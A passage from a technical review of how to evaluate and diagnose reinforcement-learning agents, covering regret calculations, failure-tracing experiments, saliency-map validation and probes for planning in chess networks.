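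The cart from the section on physical control provides a check. In that undiscounted task, the next state is $s' = s + a$, each step costs $s^2 + a^2$, the lowest total cost from state $s$ is $1.618s^2$, and the regret of an action is $2.618\,(a + 0.618s)^2$. Suppose a policy always moves halfway to zero, so $a = -0.5s$. From $s = 1$ it visits 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whose squares add up to 4/3.

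- Each step costs $1.25s^2$, so the total cost is 1.25 × 4/3 = 1.66667. The gap is 1.66667 − 1.61803 = 0.0486.
- Each action has a regret of $2.618 \times (0.118s)^2 = 0.0365s^2$, so the regrets add up to 0.0365 × 4/3 = 0.0486.

The regrets have to be measured in the states the policy itself visits. The optimal policy moves faster and visits the states 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on. Grading the slower policy's actions in those states gives a total regret of 0.0427, about 12% too low. Open-loop tests have this weakness, and the error can be much larger for a policy that strays further from the expert's path.

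### A "regret" that leaves out the future

Without $V^*$, comparing the immediate cost of the policy's action with that of the optimal action in the same state can rank policies wrongly. For the cart, the difference in immediate cost is $(0.25 - 0.382)s^2 = -0.132s^2$, and the total is −0.176, so the slower policy appears to beat the optimum. It does use less effort on every step, but it keeps the cart further from zero, and the comparison omits the cost this adds later.

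Both actions start from the same state, so the cost of being in that state cancels and only the difference in effort remains. A policy that never moves would then get the best possible score in every state, even though its total cost from $s = 1$ is infinite.

Ouerdane and colleagues define regret in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\big(c(s_k,\hat\pi(s_k)) - c(s_k,\pi^*(s_k))\big)\Big]$$

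Both terms are immediate costs evaluated at the same state $s_k$ on the learner's path. Ibrahim and colleagues define the measure the same way, with rewards in place of costs. In their tasks, as in the cart task, the immediate cost is a state cost plus an effort cost. The state cost cancels, so the printed formula measures only how much more effort the learner uses than the optimal policy would in the same states.

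The published results may be sound anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues elsewhere write regret as a difference in total reward, and their numbers fit that version. Their optimality gaps are multiples of the optimal cost, so if regret is the difference in total cost, dividing it by the gap should give roughly the optimal cost, whichever algorithm produced it:

| Experiment | Largest regret ÷ smallest regret | Regret ÷ gap, five algorithms |
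|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | 43 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Arm, one fixed start | 22 | 47 to 63 |
| Vehicle | 1,084 | 0.11 to 0.23 |

The ratios in the last column vary little compared with the regrets, as one would expect if the researchers compared total costs. But the printed formula could also give similar ratios if wasted effort made up about the same share of every learner's excess cost. Checking the public evaluation code would settle the question. Until someone corrects the formula, it's safer not to copy it.

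Ouerdane and colleagues also define a "tail-corrected" gap, which adds up the costs of the first $T$ steps, adds the discounted optimal value of the state reached, and subtracts the optimal value of the starting state. By the derivation above, this equals the summed regrets of the first $T$ actions. (They then divide it by the optimal cost.) If the evaluation of the cart stops after one step, the calculation is 1.25 + 0.4045 − 1.618 = 0.0365, which is the regret of the first action. Without the correction, it would give −0.368, and the slower policy would again seem better than optimal.

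### Finding the costly decision

When an agent usually does well in a game but sometimes loses badly, the first step in tracing the failure is to reproduce it. The researcher restores a saved simulator state from before the failure, along with the network's weights, any internal state carried over from earlier steps, and the random seeds. If the failure happens only in some repeats, the researcher needs to know how often, so that they can tell whether a later change has helped.

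When $V^*$ is known, the regret at each step shows where the agent lost value. The mistake may come well before the visible damage. If a submarine has too little oxygen left to reach the surface, $V^*$ has already fallen, and the regret occurs at the earlier step where the agent chose to stay down.

Without $V^*$, the researcher can let a stronger player, such as a search program or a chess engine, take over at different points. If the stronger player succeeds from step 400 but fails from step 600, the agent probably made the decisive error in between. Halving the interval each time locates the error in a 1,000-step episode after about ten attempts. This works best when a single mistake caused the failure. With several smaller mistakes, the stronger player's results worsen gradually, without a clear dividing line.

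Chance can also make a good decision look bad. In the earlier sticky-actions example, a safe move was worth 4 points and a risky jump 3.75 on average. If the agent jumps and gets nothing, it ends up 4 points below $V^*$, but only 0.25 is regret and the other 3.75 is bad luck. The identity holds for averages, so in any single episode the shortfall equals the regrets minus the net luck. The agent's worst episodes will therefore include many unlucky ones.

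### Finding out why the agent made it

Ouerdane and colleagues say that tasks with a known optimum show "why a method fails". This claims too much, because the optimum shows only where the errors are and how much they cost. To find the cause, the researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the failure goes away:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or memory | Retrain with the true state or a longer history as input | The agent learns the correct action |
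| Value estimates | Replace them with exact or carefully measured values | The agent chooses correctly |
| Exploration | Start some training episodes just before the costly decision | The agent learns the correct action |
| Network | Train the same network directly on reference actions | It can't reproduce them |
| Objective | Work out the best action for the training reward | It is the action the agent chose |

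The objective is often worth checking first, since this needs no retraining. In the example of clipped rewards, the agent chose the route worth 2 points instead of 5, which was correct for its training reward, so testing its perception or exploration would have wasted time.

The other tests each require several training runs, because the same algorithm can give quite different results with different random seeds. Changing one thing at a time can also miss the causes of a failure when there are two. For example, an agent that can't see a key and never explores the room containing it will still fail if a researcher fixes only one of these problems.

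Researchers have tried versions of these tests on tasks with known answers. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2020, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about current systems.

### Perception, memory and exploration

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small experiments. Each is meant to test a single ability, come in a range of difficulties, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Testing a DQN agent on the whole suite cost less than $6 of cloud computing in 2019.

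One experiment tests memory by showing the agent a signal, either −1 or 1, at the first step and requiring it to choose the same number at the last step. Its actions in between don't matter. The researchers varied the length of the episode from 1 to 100 steps and gave each agent 10,000 episodes. An agent passed at a given length if its average regret was less than 75% of the regret from random guessing, which means it chose correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

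DQN, which had no memory, learned nothing at any length above 1. An agent called A2C, whose network carried information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps and was no better than chance beyond that. The researchers could explain the sharp limit because its training adjusted the network over stretches of only 30 steps. The results showed them which ability was missing and where it ran out, but the explanation came from knowing how the agent was built. (The suite itself measures only behaviour.)

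Another experiment, called "deep sea", tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid with $N$ rows and moves down one row per step, choosing left or right. Each move to the right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, but going right every time adds 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a quadrillion with 50 rows. The penalties also discourage agents from going right. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for better exploration, performed well on the larger grids.

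An agent that always goes left in the 50-row grid makes only one mistake, its first move, which puts the reward out of reach and has a regret of 0.99. After that, left is the correct move because it has no penalty. The agent therefore has a match rate of 98% and a return of zero.

Rajan and colleagues tested perception by showing agents the states of their toy task as randomly shifted, resized, rotated or flipped images. The correct actions stayed the same, so any drop in performance had to come from the images. Performance fell as the researchers combined more of these changes. Shifts caused the most trouble, which surprised them because the type of network they used is supposed to handle shifted images well. DQN improved when they limited the number of possible shifts, so the network probably needed to see enough examples of each one.

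In a second task, an agent pushed an object towards a target point. Raising the limit on how hard it could push made the algorithms perform worse. The best possible return can't fall when an agent has more actions to choose from, so the drop in performance came from learning. Rajan and colleagues attribute it to exploration, because the algorithms try actions from the whole permitted range.

When the target was small, the agents moved back and forth around it and took longer to finish. The researchers suspect that the agents had too little experience near the target to learn to slow down. Starting some training episodes close to the target would test this.

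### Value estimates and training objectives

Researchers can check some parts of a learning algorithm without knowing the optimum. For example, the estimates from PPO's critic should equal $V^{\pi}$, the current policy's value, which researchers can measure by running the policy many times.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports such checks on PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, in the MuJoCo tasks. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the critic fitted its training targets well, but its estimates differed from the policy's actual returns by about 50%. A critic can fit its targets closely and still be wrong because the targets are partly based on its own previous estimates.

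Ilyas and colleagues also checked the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm changes the network's weights to improve the policy. Standard programs estimate it from about 2,000 decisions. They compared these estimates with one based on ten million decisions, which they treated as the true gradient. The estimates matched it poorly, especially late in training and in harder tasks, and some had no correlation with it or a negative one.

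Yet the agents kept improving. A part of an algorithm can therefore be very inaccurate without causing an agent to fail, and only a replacement test can show whether it is the cause. The critic's effect on performance was also hard to predict from measurements alone. At the usual sample size, the critic made the gradient estimates only slightly less noisy, but agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

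PPO and TRPO add another possible mismatch between what a researcher wants and what the agent learns, which can occur even if the reward and the discount are exactly right. Each update improves a substitute for the expected return, calculated from recent experience. Ilyas and colleagues found that changes that improved this substitute also improved the actual return early in training, but later such changes often made it worse. With far more data, the problem largely disappeared for TRPO but not for PPO.

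### Networks and training data

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, came closest to testing causes one at a time. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains a network to estimate $Q^*$. The researchers calculated the exact $Q^*$ for eight small tasks, including grid worlds and versions of Pendulum and MountainCar with their states divided into cells. They then ran three versions of the algorithm. The first used the task's rules to update its estimates for every state and action. The second learned from samples, and the third also stored and reused its samples, much as DQN does.

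Even the first version, when used with small networks, often produced estimates much worse than the best approximation of $Q^*$ that the same network could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the network also has to represent all the intermediate estimates on the way to $Q^*$. A small network that passes the network test in the table above, by reproducing the reference actions when trained on them directly, may therefore still be too small to find them by Q-learning, so it makes sense to try a larger network too.

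With sampled data, overfitting became a problem, and too many training updates per sample lowered the agents' returns. The researchers used the true answers to stop each round of updates at the best moment, which improved returns modestly. This can't be done on an ordinary task, but it shows roughly how much a better stopping rule could improve returns. Larger networks did best overall, despite their greater risk of overfitting.

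Fu and colleagues separately tested two changes that researchers had often blamed for unstable Q-learning, and found that both mattered little. The training targets change as the estimates change, but fast-changing targets did no harm except with the smallest networks. The mix of states in the data changes as the policy does, but the amount of change had little to do with returns. Estimates that grow out of control, another well-known danger, occurred in only 0.9% of their experiments.

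Which states the training emphasised made a bigger difference. In the version that reused samples, with two layers of 64 units, agents earned these shares of the optimal return:

| Training emphasis | Share of optimal return |
|---|---|
| States and actions of the optimal policy | 0.21 |
| All states and actions equally | 0.25 |
| States and actions of the learner's current policy | 0.39 |
| The researchers' best method | 0.51 |

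Concentrating on the optimal policy's behaviour gave the worst result of the four, probably because an optimal policy rarely visits the states that follow a mistake, where a learner needs good estimates. The proposed method gives more weight to situations where the estimates are poor, while keeping the training data varied.

These results come from small tasks, and the relative importance of the causes may differ in larger ones. Fu and colleagues checked some of the trends with continuous-control algorithms in HalfCheetah, Hopper and two similar tasks. Larger networks again did best, and the estimates rarely diverged.

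### Probe environments and recent benchmarks

Programmers can catch many coding errors with even smaller tasks, often called probe environments, whose correct answers are obvious:

| Task | Correct answer | Where to look if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one action, reward of 1 | A value of 1 | The critic's training |
| One step, reward equal to the number shown (1 or −1) | A value equal to that number | The path from the input to the critic |
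| Two steps, reward of 1 at the end, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Values of 0.9, then 1 | Discounting or the end of the episode |
| One step, two actions, only one of which earns 1 | Always choose that action | The policy's training |

Each of the four tests takes seconds to run. The order matters because there is no point in running the third test if the first fails. In the third, values of 0.81 and 0.9 would mean the program applies the discount once too often. An algorithm that passes all four may still fail on a real task, but a researcher can then rule out several simple explanations for the failure.

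Unlike bsuite, the recent benchmarks from the last section supply the correct action for every state of a continuous task. Pleiss and colleagues criticise bsuite for offering only discrete actions and no systematic way to test agents outside their training conditions. But the new experiments mostly change the task and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. The comparison of the Adam and RAdam optimisers is an exception, because it changed one part of PPO.

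The tasks of Ibrahim and colleagues would also allow replacement tests like those on Q-learning. On their arm, the exact optimal cost of any action is

$$Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + (a-a^*)^\top B(s)\,(a-a^*)$$

where $B(s)$ is the matrix from the regret formula in the last section. A researcher could give SAC this formula in place of its learned critic. If SAC then came close to the optimum, its critic was the likely cause of its earlier losses. If it still did badly, the fault would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how it trains its policy.

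### Comparing actions when nobody knows the optimum

In an ordinary Atari game or robot task, a researcher can test a suspicious decision by restoring the state before it. From there, the agent takes its original action in some runs and an alternative in others, then acts as usual. The researcher compares the average returns of the two sets of runs.

If the alternative earns more, the agent's policy contains an error, because a policy that took the alternative here and otherwise played as before would do better. But the error may be in a later decision. In the one-player version of the left-or-right game, going right and then up earns 6, right and then down earns 0, and left and then up earns 4. Suppose an agent goes right and then down, but would have gone up after moving left. Switching its first move to left raises its return from 0 to 4, even though right was the correct first move and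 the mistake was going down afterward.

Testing the later decision first avoids this confusion. Going up instead of down raises the return from 0 to 6, and once that decision is corrected, going right gives a higher return than going left. To prove that the original action was wrong, a researcher has to show that no continuation after it could have matched the alternative's return, using an upper bound like the one for the falling robot.

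If no alternative earns more, that doesn't prove that the original action was correct. The agent may make the same later mistake after every alternative, or an improvement may require two changes at once. For example, fetching a key doesn't increase the reward if the agent never takes it to the door.

These comparisons can also require a lot of computing. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the returns and $d$ the difference to detect. The number of runs needed for each action is about

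$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 10 points, this gives:

| Difference in return | Runs per action |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 1,570 |
| 0.1 points | 157,000 |

So a researcher could find policy B's five blunders with fairly few runs, but could hardly confirm one of policy A's fifty small errors. Comparing all 18 joystick actions closely enough to detect a 1-point difference takes about 28,000 runs. Testing 17 alternatives against the original also raises the risk that one looks better by chance. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% significance level among the 17 tests, brings the total to roughly 52,000 runs.

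Testing both actions with the same random events can reduce the number of runs needed. Ouerdane and colleagues do this when they compare whole policies. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 1 point. The correlation tends to be weaker in games, where one different move can soon lead to an unrelated situation.

In a deterministic simulator with a deterministic policy, running each action once gives the exact difference between them. That difference may still be an accident of timing, such as an enemy arriving one frame later. Repeating the comparison from states saved slightly earlier and later shows whether the advantage persists.

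Researchers can also save time by stopping each run early and using the critic to estimate the remaining return, but the comparison then depends on the critic's accuracy. If 100 points remain and the estimate is off by half, as on Walker2d, the error is 50 times the 1-point difference in question. Some of the error cancels if the critic's estimates are wrong in the same way for both branches, but there is little reason to expect this when the two actions lead to very different situations.

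## Testing explanations of a policy

An agent can choose the correct action for a bad reason. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle will therefore make nearly the same moves as one that follows the ball, and the two would score nearly the same even if every reference action were correct.

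Whether an action was right depends on $Q^*$, but why the policy chose it depends only on the policy. To find out, a researcher can change one thing in the situation and see whether the policy responds. Let $s'$ be the same situation as $s$ except that the opponent's paddle is somewhere else. The paddle's effect on the probability of action $a$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s')$$

This formula does not include an optimal value. An explanation is faithful if it predicts such effects correctly, whether the action was good or bad.

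Explaining why an agent acted mostly doesn't require reference actions, though Gavenski and Rodrigues list interpretation among the purposes harmed by their absence. Reference actions do help researchers distinguish an error from an unusual good move, such as the Q\*bert agent's jump off the platform to earn an extra life, and select positions with only one correct move. They also provide labels for concepts such as "winning", which endgame tables define exactly, so researchers can look for the concept inside a network without relying on the network's own evaluation of the position.

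### Saliency maps

Many explanations of game-playing agents start from a saliency map, a heat map over the screen that shows which parts of the image affect the network's output. Some methods calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, while others blur or cover a region and measure how much the output changes. Attribution is the broader term for dividing the credit for an output among the inputs or among features inside the network.

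A saliency map may show that the ball matters to an agent, but people usually want to know how the agent uses it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

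Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on agents trained with A2C. They used Toybox, the rewritten Atari games described earlier, to change the game's state and not just its pixels.

In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. Moving the bricks sideways made the tunnel less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This shows that the map depended on location, but it does not show where the agent was aiming. The earlier Toybox experiment is more direct evidence against the claim that agents aim at the tunnel, because its agents favoured one part of the board wherever the tunnel was.

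In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers held the score constant, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27. The saliency maps correctly suggested that the agent used the score, but they couldn't show how it did so or predict which changes would reduce its reward.

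The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watched nearby enemies to avoid them. In ordinary play, one of the five enemies became somewhat more salient as it approached (a correlation of −0.28), so the paper's statement that there was clearly no correlation is a little too strong. But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away themselves, the change in distance had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04).

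None of these tests required a correct action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't use one either. It tracks which objects agents attend to during training and relates this to how well they perform when Breakout is changed.

### Grading maps with chess puzzles

A puzzle with one winning move gives human experts something definite to explain. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, used such puzzles to grade saliency maps, including those from their own method, SARFA. It removes one piece at a time and recalculates the engine's value for every move. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these values into shares that add up to 1, and $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chosen move's share. A second number, $K$, starts at 1 and shrinks as the removal upsets the balance among the other moves. The piece's saliency is

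$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and the only two alternatives have a value of 1 each:

| Effect of removing the piece | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move's value falls to 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| One alternative's value rises to 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The method correctly ignores a piece that matters equally to every move. By the paper's definition, the piece in the last row should also count for little, because the chosen move is worth just as much without it. The method doesn't discount that piece enough.

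Three strong players marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and Puri and colleagues took the majority view. SARFA's scores had an AUC of 0.92, which means that a piece the experts had marked would outrank one they hadn't about 92% of the time. In a separate test, 40 club-level players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. (The text describes the maps with the 25% result as marginally better than none, which contradicts the paper's own table.)

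The known solutions make this grading possible, but a high grade means only that the map agrees with how a strong human would justify the move. Most of the maps explained moves by Stockfish, which examines huge numbers of positions and may have chosen the same move for different reasons. If an agent finds the right move for a strange reason, an accurate map could even get a low grade, because it will highlight pieces that no expert would mark.

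Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that a map should explain rewards instead of actions, because actions in reinforcement learning have no labels. In their example, a car avoids an oncoming vehicle equally well by moving left by 0.12 or 0.15, so a map that explains the exact number may highlight irrelevant details. They therefore train a second network to mask the image in a way that preserves the agent's reward. This helps show what information the policy needs to perform well, but it can hide the policy's responses to irrelevant details. If a billboard shifts the steering from 0.12 to 0.15, a reward-based map can leave the billboard out, even though the policy might respond to it more strongly on another road.

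### Editing a CoinRun agent

A more demanding test is to edit the network and see whether the predicted failure follows. One team used attribution to find features in a hidden layer of a CoinRun agent that seemed to detect particular objects. If one feature really detected buzzsaws, disabling it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change little else. The team altered the weights by hand and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause:

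| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Both edits had the predicted effect. The increase for enemies moving right is probably because enemies can turn round. But the explanation was incomplete. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit to blind the agent to buzzsaws caused only about 39% as many extra failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

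The team could do all this without knowing the best jump in any level. Varied training was more important. Two researchers judged 70–96% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4–53% in agents trained on 100 levels. The team acknowledged that these ratings were subjective. If the pattern is real, ordinary Atari agents may be hard to interpret because they see so little variety, rather than because reference actions are missing.

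### Atari agents on modified games

Saliency maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested what the agents relied on. Their tool, HackAtari, alters Atari games by writing to the console's memory. In one altered version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, so a player who watches it should do at least as well.

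They tested agents trained only on the original games, and also recruited people online. Each of the 128 people in the final analysis played one original game for about half an hour, then a modified version for 15 minutes. IMPALA, in the table below, is an agent with a larger network than DQN's. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of their results:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
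|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stays still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement-learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts, selecting "the right actions for the wrong reasons". The performance drops they report are large, but some support this conclusion better than others.

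Recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout doesn't change the rules, so the best possible return stays the same. PPO scored 387 points less after the recolouring, so its optimality gap grew by exactly 387 points, though nobody knows how large the gap was before. An agent that has never seen a red ball may fail to recognise it. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that the agent had a bad reason for its moves when it could recognise the ball.

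In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the cars are stopped, the correct action is almost always to walk forward, so an agent's actions can be checked against a known answer. DQN's score of 0 in this modified game must be the result of errors, while IMPALA performed well.

Removing the enemies in Kangaroo changes which actions earn points. The player is supposed to reach her joey but also scores by punching monkeys, and the agents tended to punch monkeys instead. PPO earned 13,525 points this way, over four times a human expert's score, so punching may well have been the correct choice under the programmed reward. Without monkeys, the agent has to do something it never learned. The drop in score shows that the agent can't adapt and that its behaviour didn't match the designers' intention, but it doesn't show that the agent played the original game badly. The same problem arises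 in Seaquest, where removing the enemies leaves no submarines to shoot.

Pong provides the best evidence that some agents learn a shortcut, using the opponent's paddle as a guide. When the opponent is stationary, the ball looks the same and intercepting it is still correct, yet even an agent that received a list of object positions instead of an image fell from a score of 19 to −20. IMPALA lost only 3 points, so not every agent relies on the shortcut. A stationary opponent is also unfamiliar, and might confuse an agent that doesn't use it as a guide. A better test would vary the height of the opponent's paddle while keeping the ball's path fixed. If the agent's paddle followed the opponent's, confusion would no longer be a plausible explanation.

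The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Everyone played the modified game last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also started from low scores, which left more room to rise than to fall. In a version of Asterix that replaces the hero with Obelix, people's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but the score from random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063. Each object is therefore probably worth more points in that version.

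The main follow-up is *JAXtari* (2026), from an overlapping group. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and trained PPO agents on 15 of them. Most modifications again lowered the agents' scores, including some that made the games easier. This is useful confirmation because the new games don't share the old code, but it isn't an independent replication because the groups overlap. *JAXtari* also interprets its results more carefully, acknowledging that some modifications change the objective, difficulty or optimal policy, and recommending that visual, rule and reward changes be reported separately.

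### Looking for plans inside chess networks

Known solutions are most useful for testing whether a network plans ahead, because researchers then know which future moves to look for. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its search. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. In the simplest case, the solution is the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

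Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

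They also found a part of the network that passes information from the second move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, a probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's internal numbers, predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

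*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the search to the player's third and fourth moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves, but even for the fourth it beat a probe of a random network. The paper also reports signs that Leela considers several possible continuations, and that the importance of future moves varies a lot between types of puzzle.

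Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved because, if it goes wrong, nobody knows which line it was considering. But in these puzzles the correct moves and Leela's own moves are the same, so a match can't show which of the two the probe has found. A researcher has to compare a decoded plan with both:

| Plan matches the agent's later moves | Plan matches the solution | Likely meaning |
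|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent may be following the plan, or the probe may be solving the puzzle itself |
| Yes | No | The agent has a plan, and the plan is wrong |
| No | Yes | The network contains the solution but doesn't act on it, or the probe found the solution itself |
| No | No | The decoded plan probably has little to do with the agent's choice |

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the internal numbers after each of the 15 layers of Leela's network into a move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output did not. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

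In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last processing step, which makes it less likely that one of the many layers hit on it by luck. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the patching and probing experiments and got similar but somewhat smaller effects, so the network does seem to have looked ahead. The network's separate estimate of who is winning also favored the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

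The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted its internal numbers to counter that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good causal evidence that the preference matters, although making a network more aggressive is bound to lead it to some correct sacrifices. How the adjustment affects play in positions where a quiet move is correct is just as important for judging the explanation.

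They also checked whether the training objective explained the failure. The network is trained to imitate the moves that Leela's search examines most, and in these puzzles the search would put nearly all its weight on the solution. The network had therefore failed at the task it was trained on, rather than learning a different one. Without known solutions, a move that appears in the middle layers and then disappears would look like a mistake that the network had corrected.

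Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, allows the same comparison. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) as evidence that networks trained on Sokoban plan. On small levels, a solver can find every shortest solution and every position from which the level is still winnable. Suppose a probe decodes a plan to push a box into a corner that isn't a target square, and the agent then does so. The box can't come out again, so the solver will show that the plan was wrong. The probe can't have got that plan by solving the level. But many levels have more than one solution, so a plan that differs from the solver's isn't necessarily wrong.

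### A procedure for testing an explanation

These steps apply whether or not anyone knows the optimum:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction. "The agent watches the ball" should become "if the ball's path moves up and nothing else changes, the agent's paddle will move up".
2. Change the game's state rather than the pixels where possible, so that the result is a situation the game could produce. Make a similar change to something that shouldn't matter, as a control.
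3. Compare the policy's action probabilities before and after, across many situations. A total score mixes the first response with everything that follows.
4. If the explanation names a feature inside the network, disable that feature. Check that the predicted behaviour changes and that other abilities survive.

When the optimum is known, calculate the optimal action set before and after each change and compare it with what the agent does:

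| Correct action | Agent's action | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The agent uses the feature properly |
| Changes | Stays the same | The agent ignores something important |
| Stays the same | Changes to a wrong one | The agent relies on something irrelevant |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No sign that the agent uses the feature here |

If changing a feature makes the agent switch between two optimal actions, the agent responds to that feature, but its new action is no worse. Tests of claims about planning should use positions with one correct move, including some that the agent gets wrong, because those distinguish its own plan from the solution.

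When the optimum is unknown, the same tests can still show what the agent responds to. A tester can judge whether the response is a mistake by making changes whose effect on the correct action is clear without solving the game. For example, recolouring an object doesn't change the correct action, reflecting a symmetrical game swaps left and right, and stopping the traffic in Freeway makes the correct action obvious. If no such change is available, the tester can restore the situation and compare the returns of the two actions, as described in the last section.
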